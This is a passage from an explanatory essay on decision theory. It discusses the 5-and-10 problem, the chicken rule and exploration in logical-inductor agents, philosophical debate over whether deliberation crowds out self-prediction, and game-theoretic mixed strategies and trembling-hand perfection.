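An error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.02 in the first row and of 10 in the last. The agent in the last row is self-uncertain, since it gives taking the $10 bill a positive probability, but it still values the bill at $0, as in the spurious proof. If its estimate for the $5 bill is right, the one-cent error makes the $10 bill look worse than the $5 bill whenever the probability of taking the $10 is below 0.002.

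A low probability does this damage only while the agent has little data. Over a million days, an agent that takes the $10 with probability 0.001 takes it about 1,000 times and gets $10 each time. It can then correct the top of the ratio, even though the daily probability is still 0.001.

The infinitesimal probability δ that Benson-Tilsen fears from a probabilistic chicken rule is an extreme case of the same problem. It is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A perfect reasoner that has deduced what the $10 bill pays computes 10δ/δ and gets 10, so δ is enough for this reasoner. But a reasoner whose estimate of the numerator is off by any ordinary amount, even a trillionth of a cent, gets an infinitely large error. It also can't expect to correct its estimate through experience, because the expected number of times it takes the $10 over any ordinary number of days is still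 infinitesimal.

The wealthy trader in Garrabrant's example depends on the same gap between probability and experience. Sam Eisenstat, whose results *Troll Bridge* presents, notes in a comment on Garrabrant's post that a trader can build conditional contracts out of ordinary bets. For example, let q be the false price that the trader wants to enforce for the $10, with utility scaled so that the $10 is worth 1. The trader sells one share that pays the agent's utility if the agent takes the $10, and buys q shares that each pay 1 if the agent takes the $10. At the enforced price, the sale brings in what the purchase costs, so the trader spends nothing. If the agent takes the $5, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the $10, the trader pays out 1, receives q, and loses 1 − q. Its losses therefore depend on how often the agent takes the $10, not on the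 market's probability that it would.

A reader of the post suggested countering the wealthy trader by adding traders that bet on every action, so that the market always gives each action a probability of at least epsilon, without forcing the agent to take any of them. Eisenstat replied that the wealthy trader would not lose money this way, because the actions have to happen sometimes, not just be expected with some probability. Suppose the added traders hold the probability of the $10 at 0.05 while the agent takes the $5 every day. The false price then remains, although the agent has the strongest of the three forms of self-uncertainty, a fixed minimum probability on every occasion.

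Garrabrant gave a similar answer when he presented a version of his exploring agent in a short talk, *What Would I Do?*. A listener complained that the agent gets accurate beliefs only by pretending that it will sometimes do things it probably never will. Garrabrant agreed that the device was awful but said the agent wasn't pretending, since it really does take these actions at a rate of epsilon. A later commenter was puzzled by this, because logically any probability above 0 should be enough to avoid conditioning on a falsehood. The commenter is right about the logic, but the wealthy trader's strategy works as long as the agent never fulfills the condition, even if the condition isn't certain to be false.

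A market can't easily keep a fixed positive probability on something that never happens. The traders that hold the probability at 0.05 lose five cents a share every day until they run out of money. Unless they have outside funds, the probability of an action can stay above a fixed epsilon only if the agent keeps choosing that action at least occasionally. Garrabrant proves results of this kind by assuming that the probabilities behave otherwise and looking for a bet that would then make money forever. So with a good predictor and a fixed epsilon, an agent that stays uncertain of its choice also gets experience of each option, though not necessarily at a steady pace. Garrabrant adds that an agent that always takes the action it thinks less likely may still make the same choice many times in a row.

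This link fails if epsilon shrinks over time. In the discussion of *What Would I Do?*, Garrabrant describes a group of traders that can defeat any exploration threshold that falls to zero at a quickly computable rate. With the two bills, two traders are enough. Suppose the agent takes any bill if its probability of taking that bill on day n is below 1/n, and consider only days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On these days, the first trader prices the $10 at 0, and the second keeps the probability that the agent takes the $10 just above 1/n, so the exploration rule never triggers. The second trader's shares never pay, but they cost about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so buying one on each of these days costs about 1 in total. The agent never takes the $10 on these days, although it always gives doing so a positive probability. With a fixed threshold of 0.01, the second trader would lose a cent per share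 on each of these days, and its losses would grow without limit.

Truly random exploration doesn't remove the difficulty. *Density Zero Exploration*, a 2017 post that credits its idea to Garrabrant, considers an agent that explores with probability 1/n on day n. This is enough to bankrupt a trader that holds a false price every day. But a trader that does so only on days that are powers of 2 can expect the agent to explore on those days about once in total. The trader then loses only a finite amount, and if those are the days when the choice matters most, the agent does badly on them.

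The agent therefore has to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that an efficient trader could pick out. The post gives each of these sets a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and has the agent explore on the kth day of a set with a probability of at least the set's weight divided by k. Suppose there were only two sets, all days and the powers of 2, each with a weight of one half. Day 1,024 is the tenth power of 2, so the agent explores on it with probability 1/2 × 1/1,024 + 1/2 × 1/10, or about 5%, compared with 0.1% under the plain 1/n rule. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so any trader that keeps up a false price on one of these sets eventually runs out of money, even though the overall exploration rate falls to zero.

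All of this concerns how trials are spread over a long series of choices. The chicken rule applies to each choice separately, so it does not require trials to be spread in any particular way.

### One choice and many

Exploration was already a standard way to gain information in the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler plays many times on a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose one machine always pays $5, and another either always pays $10, with 20% probability, or never pays. A gambler with a single play should choose the first machine, since the second pays only $2 on average. With 100 plays, it is better to try the second machine first. The trial costs $3 on average, but there is a 20% chance that it will bring an extra $5 on each of the other 99 plays, for an average gain of $99. The trial is worthwhile on average if there are more than four plays in all.

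A gambler who has done this calculation can be certain of trying the second machine first and still learn just as much from the trial. *Musings on Exploration* argues that the value of this information is the true reason to explore, and gives AIXI as an example. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans for its total future reward. It has no exploration rule, and it tries things out when it expects the knowledge to gain it more reward than the trial gives up. The agents built on logical inductors can't reason this way, because they score each round separately. Information that helps only in later rounds adds nothing to the current score, so someone has to impose exploration as a rule.

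Planning for information doesn't guarantee that an agent gets it. The same post cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, in which AIXI starts out with a strong belief that any departure from a certain sequence of actions leads to hell. It follows the sequence forever and never tests the belief. The post compares AIXI to the wealthy trader, which also avoids the one action that would correct it. AIXI's conditional beliefs about the actions it avoids are well defined but wrong, so an agent that has to learn from experience has a problem that the chicken rule doesn't address.

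In a single choice between the two bills, exploration can't give the agent any information it will use. It only makes the conditional defined, which is all an agent needs if it knows how the universe works. Eisenstat makes a related point about Garrabrant's version of the problem, where the agent's utility is by definition its choice divided by 10, which is easy to prove. Suppose the logical inductor gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved and respects simple logical consequences. The probability of taking the $10 and getting a utility of 1 then equals the probability of taking the $10, so the ratio is 1 however small that probability is. On Eisenstat's account, such an inductor solves the problem without exploration. He explains that the inductive approach was meant for other problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions will lead to and has to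 generalize from past cases.

In a sound system the chicken rule never triggers, so the agent loses nothing by having it, while exploration gives up some reward each time it happens. Over a million days, an agent that still takes the $5 on 1% of days gives up about $50,000. If it explores with probability 1/n on day n, it takes the $5 about 14 times and gives up about $72, but it is then exposed to the trader that works only on sparse days. The loss from exploring can be far greater where some actions do irreversible harm.

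A commenter under *Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent built on a logical inductor does most of its learning from the exploration of similar but simpler agents. An agent with an enormous brain that faces the two bills only once can simulate an agent with a somewhat smaller brain in the same position, see it take the $10, and learn how the choice relates to the payoff. The single choice is then part of a series. The post's author replied that the standard theory still requires infinitely many exploratory rounds over all time, so an agent of this type would not explore any less. The comment shows that the agent need not gain the experience itself, but not that self-uncertainty can replace the experience, because some agent, real or simulated, still has to take the $10.

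### What Löb's theorem contributes

The two defenses also protect against failures that arise in different ways. Löb's theorem makes the spurious proof inevitable for an agent with the wrong program, whereas the wealthy trader is only a possibility. Garrabrant proves that at least one logical inductor makes the agent always end up taking the $5, but other inductors may lead it to take the $10. What a reinforcement learner ends up doing likewise depends on its starting estimates. Eisenstat defends the attention to a hostile trader by arguing that the behavior of logical inductors is hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case.

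This inevitability does not carry over to high probability, and the proof of Löb's theorem shows why. The usual proof for a sentence P uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". In one step, if PA proves L, it also proves that L is provable. With probabilities, L becomes "if L has probability at least 0.95, then P", and the corresponding step would require the reasoner to know its own probabilities exactly. In theories like Christiano's, it knows them only to within a small margin. If L has a probability of exactly 0.95, the reasoner may be sure only that L's probability is above 0.949, which doesn't establish that it is at least 0.95, as the condition in L requires.

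A reader of *Probabilistic Löb Theorem*, a post on LessWrong, asked whether this margin had any intuitive justification besides getting rid of the theorem, and the reply was that none was apparent. But there is a short argument that the theorem has to fail for high probability anyway. A sensible reasoner can prove that it gives the sentence "0 = 1" a probability below 0.95. It can therefore prove "if '0 = 1' has probability at least 0.95, then 0 = 1", because the first part is false. If Löb's theorem held for high probability, the reasoner could then prove that 0 = 1. PA avoids this result because, unless it is inconsistent, it can't prove that "0 = 1" is unprovable.

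With the two bills, then, an agent might prove "if I am at least 95% confident that I will take the $5, then I will take it" without being led to take the $5. High confidence can still be self-fulfilling, but it is no longer logically unavoidable. But an agent that gives probability 1 to everything it proves is still exposed to the original argument through its proofs. So there is a break in Demski's series between the chicken rule for probabilities, which guards against an argument that Löb's theorem makes unavoidable, and epsilon-chicken, which guards mainly against bad estimates.

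*Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent able to rewrite its own program would delete its exploration step. The commenter who calls the two defenses closely analogous, but only on present understanding, replied that an agent could see that without the chicken rule it would lose the ability to reason about the actions it doesn't take. It would therefore have a reason to keep the rule, even though the rule never needs to trigger. An agent that recognized exploration as useful might keep it for a similar reason. But the commenter also raised the failure of Löb's theorem. What researchers know about such self-modification in purely logical agents relies heavily on that theorem, so the answer for exploration could turn out very different.

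Later work leaves open how much the two defenses differ. Payor's lemma is a relative of Löb's theorem with a simpler proof, and programs can also use it to establish mutual cooperation. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* offers a proof that a version of the lemma holds for probabilities, although its author was not yet satisfied that the assumptions were reasonable. If they are, some self-fulfilling arguments also work for agents that are merely confident, and the failure of Löb's theorem is a weaker reason to treat the two defenses as separate.

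## Whether unfinished deliberation already supplies the uncertainty

The chicken rule and exploration are both extra clauses in an agent's program, but a person choosing between two bills seems to need neither. She doesn't know which one she will take because she hasn't made up her mind. A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* dismisses exploration as a hack for this reason, and says a good decision theory should need only the natural amount of uncertainty an agent has when it "could still stumble on a good argument" for any of its options.

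In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent partway through its deliberation might give taking the $10 a probability of 0.3. As with exploration, any positive probability is enough for an agent that knows how the universe pays out to value the bill correctly. The agent would not need to toss a coin or threaten to defy its own proofs. The commenter suggests that somebody ought to formalize this idea, but it raises two difficulties. Some philosophers deny that an agent can have a probability for its own choice while it is still deciding. Even if it can, it may become certain of its choice before it has finished using the uncertainty to value its options.

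### The thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction

The slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction is Isaac Levi's. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of it. The weak thesis is that an agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing among. The strong thesis is that it assigns those options no probabilities at all. Both concern only the agent's own present choice. On the usual version, other people may predict what the agent will do, and the agent may do so itself at other times.

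The weak thesis is close to self-uncertainty. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, weakens it further by requiring only that each option be a "serious possibility", meaning that it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. Such an option may still have probability 0. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads has probability 0 of failing to settle at one half, yet nothing rules this out. Levi's version therefore resembles the condition secured by the chicken rule, that the agent has disproved none of its actions, while Rabinowicz's version requires positive probabilities wherever there are probabilities.

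The main dispute is over the strong thesis. Spohn (1977) supports it by arguing that an agent deciding what to do needs to know only what each act would bring and how much it would like the result. The agent doesn't need to know how likely it is to perform each act, so Spohn concludes that it makes no sense to ascribe such a probability to the agent.

Rabinowicz replies that this would make the probabilities idle, which is no reason to give them up. An hour earlier, the agent may have had good evidence about what it would choose, and starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. In the standard theory, an agent's preferences between events beyond its control also play no part in its choice, yet nobody concludes that the agent lacks those preferences.

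### Betting on one's own act

Spohn's other argument starts from the usual way of measuring probabilities by bets. An agent with a probability of 0.45 for rain should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains. The agent's betting rate is the price divided by the prize, and on this account that rate is its probability.

Suppose the agent can now bet on which bill it will take. One bet on the $5 bill costs $12 and pays $18. If the agent buys it and takes the $5, it gains $6 on the bet and ends with $11, which beats the $10 bill. Another bet on the $5 bill costs $4 and pays $6. Buying it and taking the $5 would leave the agent with only $7, so it refuses the bet and takes the $10. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, two thirds, so no betting rate can explain why the agent buys one and refuses the other. Therefore, if probabilities are betting rates,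 the agent has no probabilities for its own acts.

Rabinowicz, who reconstructs the argument this way with different figures, finds a hidden assumption in it. Buying the $12 bet is wise only if the agent is sure that it will then take the $5, because otherwise it loses the $12. It could be sure of this if it were certain that it is rational. But an agent that is certain of its own rationality, and can work out which option is rational, is also certain of its choice, so the argument for the strong thesis would contradict the weak thesis.

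A modified form of the argument survives, which assumes only that the agent thinks it would probably take the $5 after betting on it. Offering the bet then makes the agent more likely to take the $5, and a bet can't measure a probability that the offer itself changes. Rabinowicz objects that this applies equally to bets on what the agent will do next week, and most people accept that the agent can have probabilities for that. Hájek gives an example that doesn't involve a choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he had a million dollars at stake. He still has that high confidence without the bet, even though the bet would lower it.

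Rabinowicz designs a wager that does not affect the agent's choice. The agent commits to a bet on its own act A, with price C and prize S, without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell the bet. Buying is worth P(A) × S − C, and selling is worth the negative of that. If the agent judges such commitments by their worst case, it accepts only when both amounts are zero, so C/S must equal P(A). Rabinowicz concedes that an agent would rarely be so ignorant of which side it will get. But the example shows that a probability for one's own act can be connected to betting, even if nobody can measure it in practice.

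Levi instead considers a bet on the better option. Suppose the bet costs 99 cents and pays $1 if the agent takes the $10 bill. The agent now has four options.

| | Buys the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $10 | $10.01 | $10.00 |
| Takes the $5 | $4.01 | $5.00 |

At any price below $1, the best option includes the bet, and at $1 the agent loses nothing by buying it. Its betting rate is therefore 1, and if that is its probability, it is certain that it will take the $10. By the weak thesis, the $5 is then no longer an option. The same reasoning would apply to every choice, so an agent's only options would be the best ones, and a rule of rational choice would never exclude anything. Levi wants rules that sometimes exclude something, so he concludes that the agent should have no probabilities for its options. He doesn't say that having them is incoherent, but that they would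 be "a useless epiphenomenon" if the agent couldn't use them to calculate expected values.

Rabinowicz replies that willingness to accept a package doesn't imply willingness to accept one part of it. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls the whole package, so such doubts don't arise, and that an agent considering the bet by itself is predicting, not deliberating. This answer defends the calculation in the table but not the step from a betting rate of 1 to a probability of 1, which Levi himself calls a supposition. Someone who takes probability to measure strength of belief can accept everything in the table and still say that the agent is only 80% sure of taking the $10.

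Hájek also objects that even an agent that is certain to choose rationally may not know which option is rational. Until it works this out, the inferior options remain serious possibilities. Like the commenter, Hájek thus attributes the agent's uncertainty to its unfinished deliberation.

### Suspending a prediction

Hájek also complains that the strong thesis makes probabilities vanish and reappear. In the morning, a diner assigns a probability of one half to ordering red wine. On this thesis, she loses that probability when she starts to deliberate at seven, though no evidence explains the loss, and she has a probability again once she has decided.

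Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend the thesis by arguing that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it, but she found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. A constable who reported that she is 75% sure would mislead his superior, yet he has no better figure to give. Her opinion is suspended while she updates it. They say deliberation is also a kind of updating, in which the agent revises its view of what it will do.

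Liu and Price's deeper reason comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person asked whether she believes it is raining looks at the weather, not into her own mind. Similarly, a person asked what she is about to do considers what is worth doing. They imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first. To answer it from evidence about his breakfast habits, he would have to stop deciding.

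This defense forbids less than the strong thesis seems to. It bars a deliberating agent from basing a probability for its choice on evidence about itself, but allows it to store an earlier probability or to form a view of its coming choice through its own tentative deliberation. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, likewise takes the issue to be whether a deliberating agent can rationally accommodate evidence about what it is likely to do. Vavova thinks Hájek rightly faults some of the arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it.

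### Having no probability and having a positive one

The strong thesis doesn't help an agent that values its actions by conditioning on them. Levi's view and conditioning both require that the agent not be certain of its choice, but Levi forbids assigning any probability to one's own acts, while conditioning needs a positive one. If taking the $10 has no probability, its expected value is undefined, just as it would be if the probability were 0.

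Levi accepts the consequence. He rejects Jeffrey's decision theory, the standard form of evidential theory, because it assigns probabilities to acts as it does to everything else. He keeps theories that take the probabilities of outcomes given each act as basic. Rabinowicz thinks evidential theory can be adapted to do the same. The agent's probabilities may have gaps, as long as someone could fill them in consistently. Hájek opposes the thesis, but he also prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic.

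In the two-bill case, this removes the division by zero but doesn't by itself exclude the spurious value. Rabinowicz suggests that the ratio rule might have to hold only where the filled-in probability of the condition is positive. Then, if someone fills in 0 for taking the $10, the agent can consistently believe that it would receive nothing given that it took the bill. Requiring a positive probability rules this out, because an agent that knows how the universe pays out must then expect $10. So excluding the spurious value still requires a positive probability, now as a condition on how one may complete the agent's beliefs.

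The gap also spreads. If an event E is more likely given act A than given not-A, the rules of probability imply that

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem considers the predictor 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes. If it gives a probability of 0.60 to the million being in the opaque box, its probability of taking only that box has to be (0.60 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.602. An agent with no probability for its choice therefore can't have one for the contents of the box. Levi concludes that the usual versions of Newcomb's problem are not proper decision problems, which is a serious drawback if one wants a theory that can handle predictors.

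Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, takes the opposite course and lets the agent keep a probability for each act throughout its deliberation. He uses a model by Brian Skyrms in which the agent repeatedly revises these probabilities by a rule such as

new P(A) = old P(A) × (value of A) / (average value of all acts, weighted by their old probabilities),

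where all values are positive. Suppose the agent begins with one half for each bill. The average value is $7.50, so the probability of the $10 rises to 2/3. In the next two rounds it rises to 4/5 and then to 8/9. The probability of the $5 keeps shrinking but never reaches 0 in a finite number of rounds. Joyce requires this of any such rule, because an act that fell straight to 0 would drop out of consideration. (He uses these probabilities for unstable choices, in which leaning toward an act is evidence against it.)

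Joyce (2002) agrees with Spohn that one should never argue "I am likely to do this, so I should". Liu and Price (2018) quote him in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* and infer that his disagreement with Levi is mostly about words. They may be right about what should move a person to act, but the difference remains for a conditioning agent, which needs the probability of its own act for its arithmetic even if that probability never counts as a reason.

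Skyrms's model is the closest thing here to a formal version of natural uncertainty. If the agent starts with the false belief that the $10 bill is worth $1, the odds shift toward the $5 bill by a factor of five in every round. The agent stays uncertain throughout but moves steadily toward the wrong choice, because its uncertainty doesn't correct its false belief.

### An agent with nothing left to work out

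An ideal reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs has no unfinished thinking. Hájek imagines Levi protesting that he meant this kind of agent, which sees the best options at once. Hájek answers that such an agent doesn't deliberate, so the thesis would have to become "rationality crowds out deliberation". He cites Robert Stalnaker, who says that a deductively omniscient agent doesn't need to work out what to do.

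This is a bigger problem for the natural-uncertainty proposal than for Levi, because unfinished thinking was the proposal's only source of uncertainty. Benson-Tilsen's agents have a halting oracle, which removes that source, and they take the worse bill if they search in the wrong order. Slepnev's agent has the same oracle and stays uncertain only because of the chicken rule.

No real agent is omniscient, but an agent can still take the $5 if it finds a spurious proof too early, as it may in Slepnev's universe with the long computation. Its deliberation is then unfinished in exactly the way the commenter describes, since a good argument for the $10 exists but the agent acts before finding it. Unfinished deliberation protects an agent only if the agent evaluates its options before it can settle what it will do. The proposal alone doesn't guarantee that order, but Nesov's time-limited chicken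 rule does if the limit is long enough.

Human freedom may involve a similar unpredictability. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, proposes that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she uses no randomness, because she may do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, herself included. This is Nesov's argument from the halting problem, applied to a person. The unpredictability comes from her readiness to defy a prediction, so it would remain even if she could think infinitely fast.

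Without such defiance, an agent can predict its action before deciding on it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer with a chip in her brain that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts and behavior. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and predicts that she will walk, although she has not yet decided anything.

### An agent with a long record

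A long record can have the same effect as the neuroscientists. Suppose an agent has faced the two bills 1,000 times and has taken the $10 every time. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a chance from a record, something that has happened s times in n trials has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next. The rule gives each bill a probability of 1/2 before the first round, and gives the $5 a probability of 1/1002 after 1,000 rounds. The agent has therefore lost nearly all its uncertainty before it begins to deliberate on round 1,001.

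Laplace's rule can overstate how uncertain an agent should be about its choice, since it treats the agent like a coin of unknown bias. An agent that knows it is a deterministic program and that it faces exactly the same input as before can infer its choice from a single earlier round.

This record does little harm, because the neglected bill is the worse one. But suppose the agent has taken the $5 bill 1,000 times, perhaps because of an early mistake. Taking the $10 bill now has a probability of 1/1002, so a one-cent error in the numerator is again enough to make it look worthless, and the agent keeps taking the $5.

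Rabinowicz defends act probabilities by saying they can help an agent deliberate efficiently, because it can spend less time on options that look unattractive and that it is unlikely to choose. This is sensible when an option is clearly bad, such as ordering a glass of petrol at a restaurant. But the agent with the bad record would think least about the option on which its estimates are worst, so it would be less likely to come across the good argument.

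Skyrms's model gives a more hopeful result if the agent's values are right. The odds that the agent takes the $10 start at 1 to 1,001 and double in each round of deliberation, so after ten rounds they are 1,024 to 1,001, and the agent is more likely than not to take it. This works from a tiny starting probability but not from 0, because multiplying 0 never makes it positive.

Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should use its record of past choices. Hájek cites Huw Price's earlier view that a deliberating agent has no evidence about its choice from its own perspective, and answers that past choices in similar situations are such evidence. An onlooker would use them to predict the choice. In a later defense, Price and Liu would have the agent set the record aside while it considers what each bill is worth. Rabinowicz describes a version in which one part of the mind holds the prediction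 and the part that chooses has no access to it.

Setting the record aside seems to be how a sensible person would escape a bad habit. But a conditioning agent that did this would lack the probabilities it needs to start deliberating. Its designer could have it start every deliberation again at one half for each bill, much as Hájek would allow someone lost in a maze to begin with equal probabilities for left and right. This would work for the two bills, but the rule would make the agent disregard good evidence about itself instead of relying on the uncertainty it naturally has, so it would be a device in the same sense as exploration.

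### What a theory of logical uncertainty would add

Benson-Tilsen hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help, by describing how to reason without knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. Such a theory might let an agent reason coherently about a computation doing something other than what it actually does. Logical inductors have since provided much of this, and to that extent the case of the omniscient agent is less persuasive.

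*An environment for studying counterfactuals* addresses the remaining problem of how to condition on an action whose probability has become negligible. One proposal, early exploration, has an early stage of the inductor do the exploring. But by the later stages, the inductor has learned that the agent won't take the action, so the problem returns. The natural-uncertainty proposal faces the same choice between earlier and later stages, since it too relies on a stage at which the agent knows less than it will later.

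The post turns this into a test for agents. The agent receives a set of probabilities that accurately reflect its own behavior, including a small chance of exploring. It also receives an observation from which it can infer whether it will explore this time, and which may contain information about the world. If the agent ignores the observation, every action has a positive probability, so it can condition on any of them. It does fairly well, but it loses anything else it could have learned from the observation. If it updates on the observation, some actions fall to probability 0, and it is unclear how the agent should value them. The post doesn't offer an agent that avoids both problems.

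A reply to the commenter agrees that exploration is a hack, but holds that where an agent's open-mindedness comes from and how it should judge the actions it doesn't take are separate questions. Natural uncertainty answers the first. An agent could preserve that uncertainty by stopping its thinking early, but it would then choose without what it could have learned by thinking longer.

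## Mixed strategies and trembles in game theory

An agent that decides by tossing a coin stays uncertain of its choice however long it thinks, unlike one that just hasn't finished thinking. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has long included reasons for players to toss coins. It also includes one theory of players who occasionally take the wrong action by mistake, and another of players who never see evidence against their mistaken beliefs. If the reasons for tossing coins also applied to the agent with the two bills, ordinary rational choice would leave it uncertain of what it will do, and exploration would need no separate justification.

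### Keeping an opponent uncertain

In matching pennies, Row and Column each show one side of a penny. Row wins $1 from Column if the two sides match and loses $1 if they don't. Mailath's textbook, *Modeling strategic behavior* (2023), uses this game to introduce mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's actions. A pure strategy gives one action probability 1. If Row settles on one side and Column anticipates it, she loses $1. If she tosses a fair coin, Column can't anticipate the result, and she breaks even on average whatever he does.

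Only Column has to be uncertain of Row's choice. Row can toss her coin an hour early, see that it landed heads, and be certain from then on that she will show heads. This does her no harm as long as Column doesn't see the coin.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. A mixed strategy can be a best reply only if every action it plays with positive probability is also a best reply. Its expected payoff is a weighted average of those actions' payoffs, so any weight on a worse action would lower it. A player who mixes must therefore be indifferent between the actions she mixes. If Column shows heads with probability q, Row expects 2q − 1 dollars from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, and these are equal only when q is one half.

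So each player's probabilities depend on what makes the other player indifferent. Suppose a sponsor adds $2 to Row's winnings whenever both pennies show heads. Column now shows heads a third of the time, because this makes Row indifferent again. Row still shows heads half the time, since Column's payoffs haven't changed.

The agent choosing between the two bills has no opponent and isn't indifferent. If it takes the $10 bill with probability p, it expects 5 + 5p dollars, so it does best when p is 1. An agent that wrongly values the $10 bill at nothing expects 5(1 − p) dollars, so it prefers p to be 0. Neither agent sees a reason to mix, although mixing would help the second one. Epsilon-exploration can't be an ordinary mixed strategy, because it gives some probability to an action that the agent considers strictly worse.

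Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, observes that if Column tosses a fair coin, Row does equally well with heads, tails or any mixture of the two. If Row knows that she is also tossing a fair coin, she finds no better strategy but many equally good ones. So although mixing is the standard advice in such games, it's unclear why she should choose a probability of exactly one half.

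### Mixtures in other players' beliefs

In 1973, John Harsanyi answered that the probability of one half can describe what Column doesn't know about Row. Suppose each player slightly prefers one side of the penny. Showing heads is worth an extra amount to Row, equally likely to be anywhere between minus one cent and plus one cent, and only Row knows the amount. The same is true of Column. In equilibrium, each player shows heads if the extra amount is positive and tails if it is negative.

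In this version, almost every player strictly prefers one side, and nobody tosses a coin. Column still assigns a probability of one half to Row playing heads, because he doesn't know her taste. As the range of tastes shrinks toward zero, the game approaches ordinary matching pennies, and the pattern of play approaches the mixed equilibrium of that game. Game theorists call this purification, and Harsanyi proved that it works for the mixed equilibria of almost all finite games.

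Purification gives the $5 bill zero probability. A taste worth a cent can't outweigh a difference of $5, so an onlooker who didn't know the agent's taste would still be sure that it takes the $10. The onlooker would be unsure only if the agent might have a taste for the $5 bill worth more than $5, and an agent with that taste would be right to take the bill. In either case, the agent knows its own taste when it chooses.

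Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, do without the private tastes. In their main results, each player chooses a definite action, and a mixture is another player's conjecture about that choice. They prove that in a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture. Column knows Row's payoffs, her conjecture about him and that she is rational, so any action he thinks she might take must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same holds with the players reversed, so each conjecture gives weight only to best replies to the other conjecture. With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger assumptions about what the players know in common.

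In this framework each player gives probability 1 to its own action. Aumann and Brandenburger consider this close to a tautology, since a conscious choice is one the chooser is aware of. The players can still compare their actions despite this certainty. A player is rational if its action does at least as well as any other against its conjecture about the other players. When Row is certain she will show heads, she evaluates tails by keeping her conjecture about Column and looking up the payoffs for tails in the rules of the game. She doesn't condition on showing tails, which would require dividing by zero.

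The rules of the game specify what would result from every action, including actions that nobody takes. An agent in the 5-and-10 problem has to derive these outcomes from its beliefs about a universe that contains its own program, and spurious counterfactuals arise in that derivation.

Uncertainty about an opponent can persist even when nothing is hidden and nobody randomizes. Gibbard illustrates this with ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two girls jump and land on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Suppose two robots, Amma and Akua, play the game, and each can read the other's program. If Amma could predict Akua in time, she would match her, and if Akua could predict Amma in time, she would avoid the match. They can't both succeed, so at least one robot is unable to predict the other before jumping. This is close to Nesov's argument from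 the halting problem, but here the robot needs to be unpredictable only to its rival and may know its own next jump.

### Trembles

Suppose two players each press a green or a red button without seeing what the other does. Each receives $1 if both press green, and otherwise neither receives anything. Both pressing green is an equilibrium. Both pressing red is also an equilibrium, even though green never pays less than red and sometimes pays more. If one player presses red, the other gets nothing with either button and so can't gain by switching.

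*Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) introduced the usual test for excluding such equilibria. The test uses modified games in which every player's hand may tremble, so that each action has at least some small probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of the modified games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

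With a minimum of 1%, the other player presses green at least 1% of the time, so pressing green earns at least one cent on average and pressing red earns nothing. Both players therefore press green as often as they can, 99% of the time, and both receive the dollar about 98% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any minimum above zero. As the minimum shrinks, play approaches the equilibrium in which both press green. No modified game has an equilibrium near the one in which both press red, so that equilibrium fails the test.

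The failing equilibrium resembles the situation of the agent stuck on the $5 bill. Both persist because some action has probability 0, and giving that action a small minimum probability is enough to end them. But in the button game, the useful uncertainty is about the *other* player. Row compares the buttons by how likely Column is to press green, and the chance that her own hand will slip doesn't affect the comparison. The agent with the two bills has nobody else to be uncertain about, so it must itself have some chance of taking the $10.

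Each player who presses red correctly expects the other to do the same and is indifferent between the buttons, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a tremble is enough to break the tie. The stuck agent, by contrast, strictly prefers the $5 because it has a false belief about the $10, so exploration can change its choice only by changing that belief.

Garrabrant's wealthy trader is a closer match for the player who presses red. Its false price costs it nothing while the agent always takes the $5, but it loses money if the agent sometimes explores by taking the $10. To the trader, this exploration is an opponent's tremble. Since pricing honestly never loses money, the false price is a *weakly dominated* strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Dán (2025) notes in the course slides *Computational Game Theory* that an equilibrium of a two-player game is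 trembling-hand perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated.

Trembles don't always lead to a better result, however. Dán's slides include a game with these payoffs, Row's first:

| | Column: low | Column: middle | Column: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: low** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
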